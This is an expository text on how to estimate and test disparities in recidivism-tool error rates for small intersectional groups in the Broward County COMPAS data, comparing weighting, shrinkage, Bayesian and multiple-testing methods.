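Pastor and colleagues used Shapley values to see which attribute is responsible for a group's high rate. This method from game theory divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the attribute values, and each one's share is the average change in the rate when it is added to the others, across every possible order. For Black men aged 25 to 45 with more than three priors, the priors contributed most to the false positive rate, followed by being Black, while being male contributed little. Averaged over all groups in the search, being Black contributed nearly as much as having more than three priors.

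The tool also looks for items called corrective items, which bring a group's rate closer to the average. The false positive rate is 6.2 points above the average for all Black men, but only 0.9 points above it for Black men with no priors. This pattern could arise even if ethnicity and criminal record do not interact, for example if being a Black man added about six points whatever his record, and having no priors subtracted about five points for every group.

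### What trained models predict

Lee and colleagues trained a neural network on the file to predict two-year recidivism, with age, gender and ethnicity among its inputs. They built it as a baseline for networks trained with a penalty on differences between groups. A neural network can learn interactions that were not specified in advance, so unlike ProPublica's regression, it does not have to assume that age has the same effect for everyone.

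Without the penalty, the network's average predictions for Black men fell sharply with age, and other groups showed a similar decline. Among people kept out of training, about a quarter of the variation in predictions was between combined groups, and the rest was between people in the same group. The predictions resemble the recorded rates because the network learned from those records. They show what a new tool trained on Broward's records would predict, and they would be much the same if COMPAS had never scored anyone.

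A model trained on the COMPAS data can still make some of the same errors as COMPAS. *FairVis* (2019), which presents a visual tool for finding such groups, describes a group of 249 people, mostly white women with a felony charge, for whom a model had a false positive rate of 39 percent. COMPAS's rate for white women with a felony charge was 38 percent, based on 139 women who did not reoffend. The paper suggests that the group may have been too small to get priority in training, or that the models may have been too simple to capture how it differs. COMPAS was not trained on this data, so the first explanation could not account for its errors here.

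Lee and colleagues plotted predictions against age only for combinations of gender and ethnicity with at least 100 people in the training data. Their plots therefore include Black and white women but not Hispanic women.

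## Why estimates for small groups are unreliable

A small group's error rate can be far from its true value by chance, even when every record is correct. The standard formula for estimating how far works well for groups of several hundred people but badly for groups of four.

### The standard error of a rate

If a share p of n people receive a label, the standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

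The standard error is the typical distance between the observed share and the true share in the population that the n people represent. In about 95 percent of samples, the observed share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, so the observed share plus or minus that amount gives a 95 percent confidence interval.

Suppose the rate among the 82 Hispanic women in the file is 40 percent. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6/82) = 0.054, and 1.96 times this is about 11 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 51 percent. The margin grows as the count shrinks:

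| Hispanic women | People | Margin either way, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 82 | 11 |
| One-third test set | 27 | 18 |
| Test set, did not reoffend | 19 | 22 |
| Test set, reoffended | 9 | 32 |

A test set could easily contain only 16 Hispanic women who did not reoffend, and the margin of error for their false positive rate would then be 24 points. The gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants that made COMPAS notorious was 21 points. With so few Hispanic women, a test could miss a gap that large for them or show one that does not exist.

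The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so halving the margin requires four times as many people. A margin of five percentage points would require about 370 Hispanic women.

Some combined groups are easier to measure. For women under 25, COMPAS's false positive rate is about 61 percent, based on roughly 150 people, with a margin of error of eight points. Even with that margin, the rate is far above the 32 percent for women as a whole.

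Most researchers want to know how COMPAS or a new model treats Hispanic women in general. For that purpose, the 82 in this file are a small sample, even though the file covers most of the people Broward County scored before trial in those two years. A statement about only what happened to these 82 women has no sampling error. The margin accounts for chance, but not for mismatched records or surplus recidivists.

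### Comparing two groups

The estimated difference between two groups contains the sampling error of both. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the groups' squared standard errors, so a large comparison group cannot make up for a small one.

Ignoring the sampling error in one of the two groups being compared makes a difference look more certain than it is, even when the groups are large. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives a 95 percent interval of 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points for the difference in positive predictive value between Black and white defendants, and concludes that the difference is statistically significant. That is almost exactly the interval one gets by treating the white defendants' value as known without error, but that value is an estimate from 854 people. When both groups' errors are included, the interval runs from about zero to 7.7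 points, and the evidence for a difference is borderline.

### Where the formula fails

The test set would include about four Hispanic women under 25 who had no new offence. At a rate of 40 percent, the formula gives a margin of 48 points, so the interval runs from −8 to 88 percent. A rate cannot be negative, so the approximation behind the formula is not valid for a group this small.

The formula fails in a worse and less noticeable way when the model labels none of the four people higher risk. Then p and the standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, which implies complete certainty from four people. If the true rate were 10 percent, the model would label none of the four higher risk in about two thirds of samples, and the 95 percent interval would contain the true rate in only 34 percent of samples.

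Ferrara and colleagues found an example in the American census data on income, in a group of two girls under 18. The standard interval for the gap between their rate of favourable predictions and everyone else's was −20.4 to −19.2 points, which would count as strong evidence of unfairness. A method designed for small samples gave an interval of −19.0 to 48.8 points, which would count as almost no evidence either way.

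### Eleven Native American defendants

In ProPublica's regression, the coefficient for Native American defendants is 1.394, nearly three times the one for Black defendants. But this estimate is based on only 11 people, and its standard error is 0.766.

The coefficient is on the log-odds scale, so the odds of a higher-risk label are e^1.394 ≈ 4.0 times those of a comparable white defendant. The interval is

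1.394 ± 1.96 × 0.766 = −0.107 to 2.895,

and converting both ends gives odds between 0.9 and 18 times as high. The same calculation for the other groups shows how much size matters:

| Compared with white defendants | People | Coefficient (standard error) | Odds multiplied by | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native American | 11 | 1.394 (0.766) | 4.0 | 0.9 to 18 |
| Asian | 31 | −0.254 (0.478) | 0.78 | 0.30 to 2.0 |
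| Other | 343 | −0.826 (0.162) | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.60 |
| Hispanic | 509 | −0.428 (0.128) | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.84 |
| Black | 3,175 | 0.477 (0.069) | 1.61 | 1.41 to 1.84 |

The model gives ProPublica's white reference man an 18 percent probability of the label. It gives an otherwise identical Native American man a 47 percent probability, but the interval runs from 16 to 80 percent, so COMPAS may have treated Native Americans much more harshly than comparable white defendants, or about the same.

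A rougher check supports the same conclusion. COMPAS labelled eight of the 11 defendants higher risk. If each had the same 46 percent chance of that label as defendants in general, eight or more would receive it about 7 percent of the time.

Even this wide interval is probably too narrow, because it relies on an approximation meant for large samples. It also assumes that the records are correct. At ProPublica's estimated mismatch rate of 3.75 percent, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the 11 people has somebody else's criminal record.

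In ProPublica's survival model, the extra effect of a high score for Native Americans is 1.956, followed by 0.083. The second figure is easy to misread as a standard error, because most other rows have one in that position, but it is probably a p-value. ProPublica marked the result as significant only at the 10 percent level, whereas a standard error of 0.083 would make it significant at a much stricter level. A p-value of 0.083 would imply a standard error of about 1.1.

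### Testing many groups at once

A test at the 5 percent level has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. Age, gender and ethnicity define 83 groups in the Broward dataset. Testing all of them would produce about 4 false alarms on average (83 × 0.05), even if the model treated everybody alike. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 99 percent.

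The tests are not independent, because each defendant belongs to seven of the groups. The average number of false alarms is still about four, but they tend to come in clusters. An unlucky run of errors among Hispanic women over 45 could also cause false alarms in the tests for all Hispanic women and for all Hispanic defendants over 45. The three alarms may seem to confirm one another even though they come from the same few people.

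The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent significance threshold by the number of tests. With 83 tests, the threshold falls to 0.06 percent, and the margin of error grows from 1.96 standard errors to 3.43. For the 82 Hispanic women, the margin grows from 11 percentage points to 19. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest this correction only for independent groups, but it also controls false alarms for overlapping groups, though it is stricter than necessary for them.

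The correction therefore reduces precision most where the evidence is already weakest. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* limits this loss by testing fewer groups. It computes joint intervals only for Black defendants, divided by gender and age, and makes the intervals wide enough that all of them simultaneously contain their true values in 95 percent of samples.

### The largest gap is usually too large

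Researchers often sum up a model's unfairness in one number, such as the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. Lum, Zhang and Bower showed in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) that chance inflates this number and every similar measure they examined. Chance pushes some groups' rates up and others down, and taking the largest gap selects the groups it pushed furthest.

For one summary, the variance of the rates across groups, the inflation has an exact formula:

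expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

The last term is never negative, so errors in different groups do not cancel out. It is also largest when groups are small.

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into between five and 150 groups, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Every summary overstated the true differences, and the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A calculation shows how much. Suppose a model is right about 80 percent of people in every group:

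| Groups | People in each | Standard error, points | Typical gap between best and worst, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 100 | 50 | 5.7 | 28 |

The model and the people are the same in both rows. Dividing them more finely created a gap of 28 points out of nothing.

Fairness research often finds larger gaps between intersectional groups than between men and women or between ethnicities. Some of those larger gaps are real, but the largest gap among 36 groups would usually exceed the gap between two genders even if none were real. Ranked lists of groups call for the same caution. Pastor and colleagues' search found a false positive rate of 68 percent for men under 25 with more than three priors. That estimate has a margin of error of about 19 points, and because it stood out in a search through many groups, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

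Bootstrapping, a popular way to measure uncertainty, does not fix this. It repeatedly resamples the observed people with replacement and recalculates the result each time. The observed rates already include random variation, and resampling adds more, so the intervals shift further upwards. In simulations with 100 groups that truly differed, Lum and colleagues found that 95 percent bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance contained the true value only 10 to 15 percent of the time.

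### Different splits, different verdicts

For a small group, whether a model is judged fair can depend on who is in the test set. Ferrara and colleagues split the Broward dataset at random 20 times, training and testing a model each time. Overall accuracy was stable, averaging 71.4 percent with a standard deviation of less than one point, but the fairness results for small groups varied. Under the common rule that a gap of more than ten points is unfair, the model was unfair to one small group in about half of the splits.

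A fixed threshold for disparity is more likely to flag a small group by chance than a large one. For 27 people and a rate of 40 percent, the standard error is about nine points, so a group of that size with no real disparity would show a gap of more than ten points about 29 percent of the time. A group as large as the roughly 875 Black men in a one-third test set would almost never show such a gap by chance.

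Averaging over many splits makes the result depend less on any one split, but it adds no new people. Twenty splits reuse the same 82 Hispanic women, so the margin of error for the whole group is still 11 percentage points.

### Fine groups and coarse groups

Himmelreich and colleagues note that broad groups can hide harm, but the narrow groups that would reveal it are often too small for reliable estimates.

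They set three conditions for a solution. It must not hold small or disadvantaged groups to a lower standard. It must apply one idea of fairness consistently, without allowing some number of people to be treated badly. It must not reward anyone for collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. This weighting gives small groups little protection, and it makes a model look worse when researchers collect more data on a poorly served group. If a model is right 15 percent of the time for a group and 85 percent overall, the group's weighted gap is 0.007 when it makes up 1 percent of the data. If researchers collect more data until the group's share is 20 percent, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, although the model has become no worse.

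### Asking whether every group has enough

Himmelreich and colleagues propose asking whether every group has good enough results, rather than whether groups have equal results. They choose a minimum standard c, such as 60 percent accuracy, and offer two tests. For each group, m is the observed accuracy and SE is its standard error.

- The optimist presumes that the model is fair and rejects it only if m + 1.64 × SE is below c for some group.
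- The pessimist presumes that it is unfair and accepts it only if m − 1.64 × SE is above c for every group.

The multiplier is 1.64 because each test is one-sided. Both tests use the same c for every group, so they meet the first condition.

How they would work in Broward is easy to calculate. Suppose a tool is 65 percent accurate for everyone, which is about how accurate COMPAS was:

| Group | People | Pessimist's bound, percent | Optimist's bound, percent |
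|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2,626 | 63 | 67 |
| Hispanic women | 82 | 56 | 74 |
| Hispanic women in a test set | 27 | 50 | 80 |
| Native American men | 9 | 39 | 91 |

The pessimist can certify this tool only up to 39 percent accuracy, which is worse than a coin toss, even though the tool treats every group alike. The optimist would pass a tool at a standard of 60 percent even if it was right about only four of the nine Native American men. For very small groups, the result depends mostly on whether a tool must be shown to meet the standard or shown to fail it.

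That is still an improvement, because it makes a hidden statistical choice explicit. The paper suggests that the pessimist's test may suit riskier uses, and a tool that helps decide who stays in jail is a good candidate. Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Ewert*.

Both tests also use the standard error formula in cases where it fails. If a tool is wrong about both members of a two-person group, the formula gives a standard error of zero, and the optimist rejects the tool however low the standard. A tool that is 65 percent accurate would get both people wrong by chance about 12 percent of the time.

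In the paper's COMPAS results, one wrong prediction put a group at the bottom by the pessimist's bound. The group was six Native American men between 25 and 45, with an accuracy of 94.4 percent and a bound of 79.1 percent. The researchers averaged three models over these six men, making 18 predictions, of which 17 were correct. The optimist's lowest bound, 99.4 percent, was for a group of 1,563 Black men in the same age range.

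These accuracies are far too high for predictions of reoffending. The researchers tested the models partly on people used to train them, but that cannot fully explain the results. Each model was trained on two thirds of the data, so 99 percent accuracy for Black men would require at least 97 percent accuracy on those the model had not seen. Ferrara and colleagues' model was 71 percent accurate on new people. The inputs probably included some information about the outcome. The figures illustrate the two tests but are not evidence about COMPAS.

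Himmelreich and colleagues concede that the optimist's test can reward collecting little data, since a group with little data rarely fails it. They trained models on growing shares of 18 datasets and found that both bounds tended to rise with more data. This is mildly reassuring, but the bounds rose partly because the models improved with more training data. A finished tool does not improve when an agency tests it on more people.

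A tool may be unfair even if it is accurate enough for each group. After Barenstein's correction, COMPAS was 68.9 percent accurate for white defendants and 62.4 percent for Black defendants. Both figures meet a standard of 60 percent, so COMPAS would pass the test despite a gap that many people consider unfair. The researchers present their tests as illustrations and don't say how high the standard should be.

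### Where to stop dividing

All of this assumes a list of groups. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) object that it is unclear where such a list should end. They argue that nobody has given a good moral reason for stopping at single attributes, that thousands of fairness requirements may leave no model that satisfies all of them, and that each combination of attributes needs a large sample of its own.

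Wu and colleagues do not offer a stopping rule. They recommend tailoring definitions of fairness to each use, and they would let false negative rates differ between groups by a small tolerance, such as five points. In a group with nine reoffenders, one person changes that rate by 11 points, so nobody could check whether the group was within the tolerance.

Statistics gives a partial answer. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how extreme a small group's results must be before their test can detect unfairness:

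| Unfavourable predictions overall, percent | Smallest detectable result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 6 of 10 people |
| 40 | 8 of 10 people |
| 50 | 9 of 10 people |
| 90 | 35 of 35 people |

An auditor could stop dividing defendants into smaller groups once the groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. But this limit depends on the amount of data, not on what the group's members experience. Under this rule, Hispanic women under 25 might deserve attention in a county with 100,000 defendants but not in Broward.

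A failure to detect unfairness does not show that a group is treated fairly. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) defines that limit as the point where uncertainty exceeds the disparity being measured, and acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified. With 19 Hispanic women who did not reoffend, a test would detect a true gap of 20 points only about 40 percent of the time. The paper's COMPAS experiment mostly avoids this problem because it includes only Black and white defendants, whose 12 three-way groups average about 200 people in each half of the data. After a correction for multiple testing, an ordinary model still showed significant gaps for about 27 of the 35 groups tested.

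There is also a limit to how far groups can usefully be divided. In a group of one, accuracy is either 0 or 100 percent, so equal accuracy for all groups would require a model that is right about everybody or wrong about everybody. The decision about where to stop has to be based on something other than the statistics, such as a history of discrimination or a specific reason to expect errors. Errors were expected for women under 25 because a score that adds the same amount for youth to both genders would overestimate their risk. Requiring a reason like this also limits the number of groups compared, which reduces false alarms and makes the largest gap less inflated. However, errors in groups that nobody had a reason to suspect would go unchecked.

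## Methods for measuring disparities in small groups

Some researchers deal with chance errors in small groups by giving those groups less weight. Others add information from similar groups, or test whether chance alone could explain a gap. These methods can give very different results for the same people.

### Weighting each gap by group size

Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap is

|overall rate − group's rate| × group's share of the population,

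and a tool passes if the result stays within a chosen limit for every group. Hispanic women are 1.3 percent of the 6,172 defendants, so a gap of 30 percentage points for them scores 0.30 × 0.013 = 0.004. Black men are 42.5 percent, so a gap of only five points for them scores 0.05 × 0.425 = 0.021, about five times as much.

Multiplying these scores by 6,172 gives the number of people in each group who would need a different label to bring the group to the overall rate, which is about 25 for Hispanic women and 131 for Black men. Someone who wants to reduce the total number of affected people therefore has a reason to start with Black men. But the Hispanic women in this example face a much larger disparity, which the score does not show.

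The weighting is also meant to reduce chance errors, which are largest in small groups, by multiplying them by the group's small share. Partly for this reason, Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*, expect estimates of this measure to be steadier than estimates of ratios between groups. But if the limit is 0.01 and the overall rate is 46 percent, a tool could label every Hispanic woman higher risk and still pass, because the gap of 54 points would be only 0.007 after weighting.

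Lowering the limit does not solve the problem. Ferrara and colleagues calculated weighted gaps for every group in their COMPAS experiment, comparing each group with everyone outside it, and found that no single limit separated the statistically significant gaps from the rest. This happens because the groups differ in size. A limit of 0.005 would allow a 30-point gap for Hispanic women, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large among 82 people. The same limit would flag a 1.2-point gap for Black men, which chance alone could easily produce.

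### Borrowing information from other groups

Hispanic women may have something in common with other women and with Hispanic men, so data about those people can help to estimate their rate. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, compared several ways of doing this. One of the simplest, called empirical Bayes, moves each group's observed rate towards the average:

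estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average),

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²).

Here SE is the standard error of the group's rate, and τ is the typical size of the true differences between groups, which the method estimates from the data. A small group has a large standard error, so w is small and the estimate stays near the average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

Suppose the average false positive rate is 32 percent and true group rates typically differ from it by ten points. This is what shrinkage would do in a one-third test set, using the actual rate for Black men and an invented result for Hispanic women:

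| | Did not reoffend | Observed rate, percent | w | Estimate, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 389 | 44 | 0.95 | 43 |
| Hispanic women | 19 | 53 | 0.47 | 42 |

The estimate for Black men barely changes, while the estimate for Hispanic women moves about halfway to the average. If the true rate for Hispanic women is 32 percent, the typical error falls from 11 points to five. If it is 53 percent, the typical error rises slightly, to 12 points, and the estimate will usually be too low.

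In this example, shrinkage improves the estimate for any group whose true rate is within about 18 points of the average and worsens it for groups further away. It is a good way to get roughly accurate estimates for most groups, but an auditor looking for the one group that a tool treats much worse than the others has more reason to be wary of it.

### A Bayesian model of the COMPAS labels

Foulds and colleagues used a more flexible version, which shrinks a group towards what its gender and ethnicity would predict instead of towards one overall average. Their hierarchical regression describes the log-odds of an outcome in group j as

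log-odds of group j ~ Normal(c + β·sⱼ, σ).

The list sⱼ contains the group's gender and ethnicity, and c + β·sⱼ is an ordinary regression in which their effects add up. σ controls how far groups may depart from that sum, and the model estimates it along with its other parameters. The estimate for a large group can move away from the sum, while the estimate for a small group stays close to it. The model gives a range of plausible rates for each group.

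The researchers used these rates to calculate two measures of unfairness, Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap and differential fairness. Differential fairness is the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two groups' rates, for either outcome. If COMPAS labelled 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another as higher risk, the value would be log 2 = 0.69. Raw counts can make this measure useless, because one small group with no higher-risk labels makes the ratio infinite.

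The experiment used ProPublica's file of 7,214 people and the usual cut-off of 5. It left out age and merged Asian and Native American defendants into "Other", so it had only eight groups. To imitate scarce data, the researchers drew samples of 1 percent of the file, about 72 people, and compared each method's estimates with a reference value from samples of full size. These are the average errors for the COMPAS labels:

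| Method | Error in log ratio | Error in weighted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proportions | 0.541 | 0.028 |
| Bayesian logistic regression | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| Hierarchical regression | 0.393 | 0.015 |
| Bayesian naive Bayes | 2.083 | 0.031 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.884 | 0.051 |

The two regressions did better than raw proportions on both measures, but naive Bayes and the neural network did worse. Naive Bayes assumes that gender and ethnicity are unrelated among people with the same outcome, and the researchers think the neural network had too many parameters for so little data. Borrowing information helps only if the model's assumptions about how groups resemble each other are roughly right. The reference value was the median estimate across all the models, so the comparison slightly favours methods whose estimates are close to the others'.

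The hierarchical model's advantage over raw proportions can nearly disappear with more data. In the supplement to the published 2020 version, Foulds and colleagues measured how far the estimated group rates were from those in a separate test set. For recorded reoffending, the average difference was 11.6 points with raw proportions and 6.8 with the hierarchical model. For COMPAS labels, the averages were 6.0 and 5.9 points, respectively. Some of the remaining difference must come from the test set, whose smallest group would have had about 18 members.

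The researchers also asked whether COMPAS enlarges differences already in the reoffending records. Using a hierarchical model, they estimated that the log of the largest ratio between two groups is most likely about 0.5 higher in the COMPAS labels than in the records, with the middle half of plausible values between 0.35 and 0.65. An increase of 0.5 makes the ratio about 1.6 times as large. They call this strong evidence that COMPAS increases bias.

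There is fairly good evidence that the labels differ more between groups than the records do, but the figure of 0.5 is probably too high. The file contains the 998 surplus recidivists, and removing them raises the ratio of Black to white reoffending from about 1.3 to 1.4, which brings the records closer to the labels. The records also reflect policing, so they are a poor baseline for how much groups ought to differ.

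### Structured regression

Foulds and colleagues model the probability of a label. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression works directly on whichever measure an auditor cares about, such as accuracy or the false negative rate. Its inputs are each group's observed result, its size, and features that describe it. These include the group's age band, gender and ethnicity, a separate indicator for the exact combination, and optional background facts such as the average number of previous hospital visits. The method chooses coefficients that minimise

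Σ (predicted result − observed result)² / SE² + λ × Σ |coefficients|,

where the first sum runs over groups. Dividing by the squared standard error makes the method follow large groups more closely than small ones. The penalty λ controls the amount of borrowing. At zero, the method returns every group's raw result, and at very high values it gives every group the same estimate. Cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and checks it on the rest, picks a value in between.

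The researchers tested the structured regression on hospital and speech recognition data, not on COMPAS. They divided samples of 5,000 diabetes patients by age, gender and ethnicity into 32 groups, eight of which had fewer than ten members. The regression estimated rates much more accurately than raw proportions did, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. But two simpler shrinkage methods, including empirical Bayes, were nearly as accurate, so most of the improvement probably comes from shrinkage.

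In the speech data, five commercial systems made the most errors for Black men and the fewest for white women. The method's drawback was that it moved the estimates for both groups towards the average. It moved them further when the researchers counted 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings. Counting recordings treats several clips of one person's voice as independent evidence, which makes the groups look larger than they are.

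The evidence about combined groups also depended on the choice of sample. There was strong evidence of an interaction between ethnicity and gender in the sample of 4,282 recordings, but their separate effects explained the results well enough in the sample of 105 speakers. Herlihy and colleagues cautiously concluded that an interaction might exist but that the data could not establish it.

This matters in Broward, where age and gender interact. COMPAS's false positive rate for women under 25 is about 61 percent, and this group is large enough for its own data to outweigh the model's assumptions. But a test set would contain only about four Hispanic women under 25 who did not reoffend, so an estimate of their rate would come almost entirely from data on other women, other young people and other Hispanic defendants. It would be a prediction based on the assumption that they resemble those people,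 and it would change little even if the tool treated them unusually badly.

### Testing whether chance could explain the gap

Ferrara and colleagues test whether a group's gap could be due to chance, without altering the group's data. Their method, size-adaptive fairness testing, starts from four counts, which are the numbers of people inside and outside the group who received each of the two predictions. The gap is the group's rate minus the rate for everyone else.

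If all four counts are at least 30, the method uses a Wald test, which treats the gap as approximately normally distributed. With p and n as the group's rate and size, and q and m as those of everyone else, the 95 percent interval is

(p − q) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m).

The method reports a disparity if zero lies outside this interval. COMPAS labelled about 42 percent of the 1,175 women and 47 percent of the 4,997 men higher risk. The gap is five percentage points and the interval runs from about two to eight, so the method would report a disparity. An auditor who ignores gaps of less than ten points would miss it.

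If any count is below 30, the method switches to Bayesian inference. It starts from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which treats every split of the population into the four categories as equally plausible, and updates it with the counts:

posterior = Dirichlet(1 + n₁, 1 + n₂, 1 + n₃, 1 + n₄).

The computer then draws many sets of four shares from this distribution and calculates the gap for each. The middle 95 percent of the gaps form the interval, and the test is again whether the interval contains zero.

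When estimating the group's own rate, this amounts to adding two imaginary people, one labelled higher risk and one not. COMPAS labelled eight of the 11 Native American defendants higher risk, so the estimate is 9/13, or 69 percent, with an interval from 43 to 90 percent. The rate for defendants in general is 46 percent, so the interval for the gap is −3 to 44 points. The disparity would not be significant under the test, but it would be if COMPAS had labelled one more of the 11 higher risk.

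The switch prevents the false certainty that the normal formula produces when everyone in a tiny group receives the same prediction. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* tested the cut-off of 30 on census income data. Switching to the Wald test at a count of 1 produced 1,159 findings of unfairness across all groups and 20 splits. Switching at 20 produced about 1,097, and higher cut-offs hardly changed the number. The roughly 60 extra findings at a cut-off of 1 were probably false alarms from groups too small for the formula.

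The flat starting distribution is an assumption that affects the smallest groups most. It pulls their estimates towards 50 percent, even if the prediction is rare in the population. For the two girls under 18 in the census data, the flat version gave an interval from −19 to 49 points. Starting from rates in the training data gave an interval from −24 to 1 point. Both intervals contain zero, but the second barely extends above it, into the range where the model would favour the girls. Bootstrapping did not help here, because it gave the same very narrow interval as the normal formula.

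### Twenty splits of the Broward data

Ferrara and colleagues' 20 random splits show how their test compares with the fixed ten-point threshold. The results describe the models they trained and not COMPAS scores. Four groups illustrate how the two methods can agree or disagree:

| Group | Fixed threshold | Size-adaptive test |
|---|---|---|
| Large gap in every split | Unfair every time | Disparity every time |
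| Smaller group with wide intervals | Unfair | No significant disparity |
| Small group with a gap near ten points | Unfair in about half the splits | No significant disparity in any split |
| Larger group with a gap near ten points | Unfair in some splits | Disparity every time |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the test. The group's gap was above the threshold in some splits and below it in others, but the group was large enough for the test to detect the gap in every split. The third row is weaker evidence, because a test that can rarely detect anything in a small group will also give consistent results.

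The same approach works for other measures, such as equal opportunity, which compares favourable predictions among people who did not reoffend. When the thesis tested this measure on the Broward data, the intervals were wider than for demographic parity because equal opportunity leaves out everyone who reoffended.

### How small is too small

The formula for the Bayesian test shows where its minimum group sizes come from, such as the 35 members needed when 90 percent of all defendants receive the negative prediction. If every member of a group of n people also receives it, the test finds a disparity only if

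0.9ⁿ⁺¹ < 0.025.

The left side is just above 0.025 at n = 34 and below it at n = 35. When nearly everyone gets a bad result, a small group in which everyone gets one looks much like the rest of the population.

COMPAS labelled only 46 percent of defendants higher risk, so by the same calculation even a group of four could show a disparity if all four had the label. Among 27 Hispanic women, at least 18 would need the label to show one. That is 67 percent, or 21 points above the overall rate, and a smaller gap would go undetected.

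These limits apply to a single test. The procedure tests every group at the 5 percent level without adjusting for the number of groups, so an auditor who runs it on all 83 groups should still expect some false alarms.

### Guarantees that cover many groups

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) introduces two procedures that do make this adjustment. One certifies that disparities stay within certain bounds, and the other flags groups whose disparities are too large. Both need only a tool's predictions and the actual outcomes for people whose data were not used to train it, so they can be applied to tools with secret formulas, such as COMPAS.

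Certification gives every group a confidence interval. In large samples, all of the intervals are guaranteed to contain their true values at once in, say, 95 percent of audits. To set their widths, the method resamples the data many times and records the largest error in any group each time, after scaling for group size. The value that only 5 percent of resamples exceed sets the margin for every group. The method accounts for overlap between groups, so it is less strict than the Bonferroni correction.

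Very small groups need special treatment because their errors would otherwise dominate the maximum. Above a minimum share of the data, 1 percent in the paper's simulations, halving a group's size makes its margin the usual 1.4 times as wide. Below that share, halving the size makes the margin four times as wide. Native Americans are 0.2 percent of the Broward file, so with the same setting their margin would be about 30 times that of a group at the minimum. The guarantee would still hold, but the interval would be too wide to be informative.

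Flagging uses a weaker guarantee, which the researchers justify by arguing that a false flag does less damage than a false certificate. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, such as five points. For each group, the method calculates a p-value for the hypothesis that the true disparity is within the tolerance. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With 48 groups and an error rate of 10 percent, it finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most k × 0.10/48, and flags the groups with the k smallest p-values. On average, no more than about 10 percent of the flags should be wrong.

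Cherian and Candès applied both procedures to COMPAS scores in a version of the file with 6,781 people. They first compared positive predictive value, the share of higher-risk labels that proved right, between Black and white defendants. With 90 percent confidence, it was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants. This seems firmer than the borderline result from the file of 7,214, where the 95 percent interval started at about zero, but it uses a different version of the data and a lower confidence level.

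They then computed joint intervals for groups by age, gender and ethnicity. Younger men tended to have higher predictive values than white defendants as a whole. The paper concludes that the results validate Northpointe's claim of equal predictive values for several groups of Black defendants, though not for all. An interval that contains zero would validate the claim only if it were also narrow enough to rule out a substantial difference in either direction.

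The flagging results are more informative. The researchers looked for groups with false positive rates more than five percentage points above average, and the procedure flagged nearly every group under 25. The high rate among Black defendants came mainly from the younger ones. The researchers also looked for unusually low predictive values and found three nested groups: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. This agrees with the other evidence that COMPAS overestimates women's risk, especially young women's, and the search accounted for the number of groups. The paper gives that number as 58 in one place and 48 in another, but the results are clear enough that the difference matters little.

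The flagging guarantee assumes that groups are not too small and that outcomes vary within them. If a group has only two people who did not reoffend, and both have the higher-risk label, every resample that includes either of them gives a false positive rate of 100 percent. The method would estimate almost no uncertainty and flag the group, although at the average false positive rate two such people would both get the label by chance about one time in ten. An auditor would need a minimum group size or a different test for such cases.

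*Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes another limit of the method, which covers only a fixed prediction model. That suits the COMPAS data, where the scores no longer change. A county that retrains its model every year would need a new audit each time.

### Bounds from single attributes

An auditor may have reliable figures for women and for Hispanic defendants but almost none for Hispanic women. Ferrara and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Molina and Loiseau that uses unfairness measured one attribute at a time to calculate bounds on unfairness between groups that combine attributes. The bounds hold with high probability, and the calculation remains practical with many attributes.

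Arithmetic shows why this is difficult for small groups. About 59 percent of the 3,175 Black defendants in the smaller file, or about 1,870 people, have the higher-risk label. Only 549 of the 3,175 are women, so at least about 1,320 of the 2,626 Black men must have the label. At most about 1,870 of the men can have it, so their rate is between about 50 and 71 percent.

The same reasoning gives no information about Hispanic women, because the totals for women and for Hispanic defendants are consistent with all 82 having the label or none having it. Narrower bounds need assumptions about how the attributes relate to each other, and nobody can check those assumptions for a group with too little data.

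### What the methods would report for 27 Hispanic women

Suppose a test set of 2,057 people contains 27 Hispanic women. A tool labels 17 of them higher risk, or 63 percent, compared with 46 percent of everybody else. This table shows what each method would make of the gap of 17 points:

| Method | Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of ten points | 17 points | Unfair |
| Size weighting | 0.002 | Passes at a limit of 0.005 |
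| Shrinkage, if true gaps are typically ten points | 9 points | Moderate gap |
| Size-adaptive test | −2 to 33 points | No significant disparity |
| Flagging gaps above five points, 48 groups | p = 0.10 | Not flagged unless all other groups are |
| Joint 95 percent intervals, 48 groups | About −14 to 48 points | Unresolved |
| Totals for single attributes | −46 to 54 points | No information |

The joint interval uses the Bonferroni correction as an approximation, and resampling would make it somewhat narrower.

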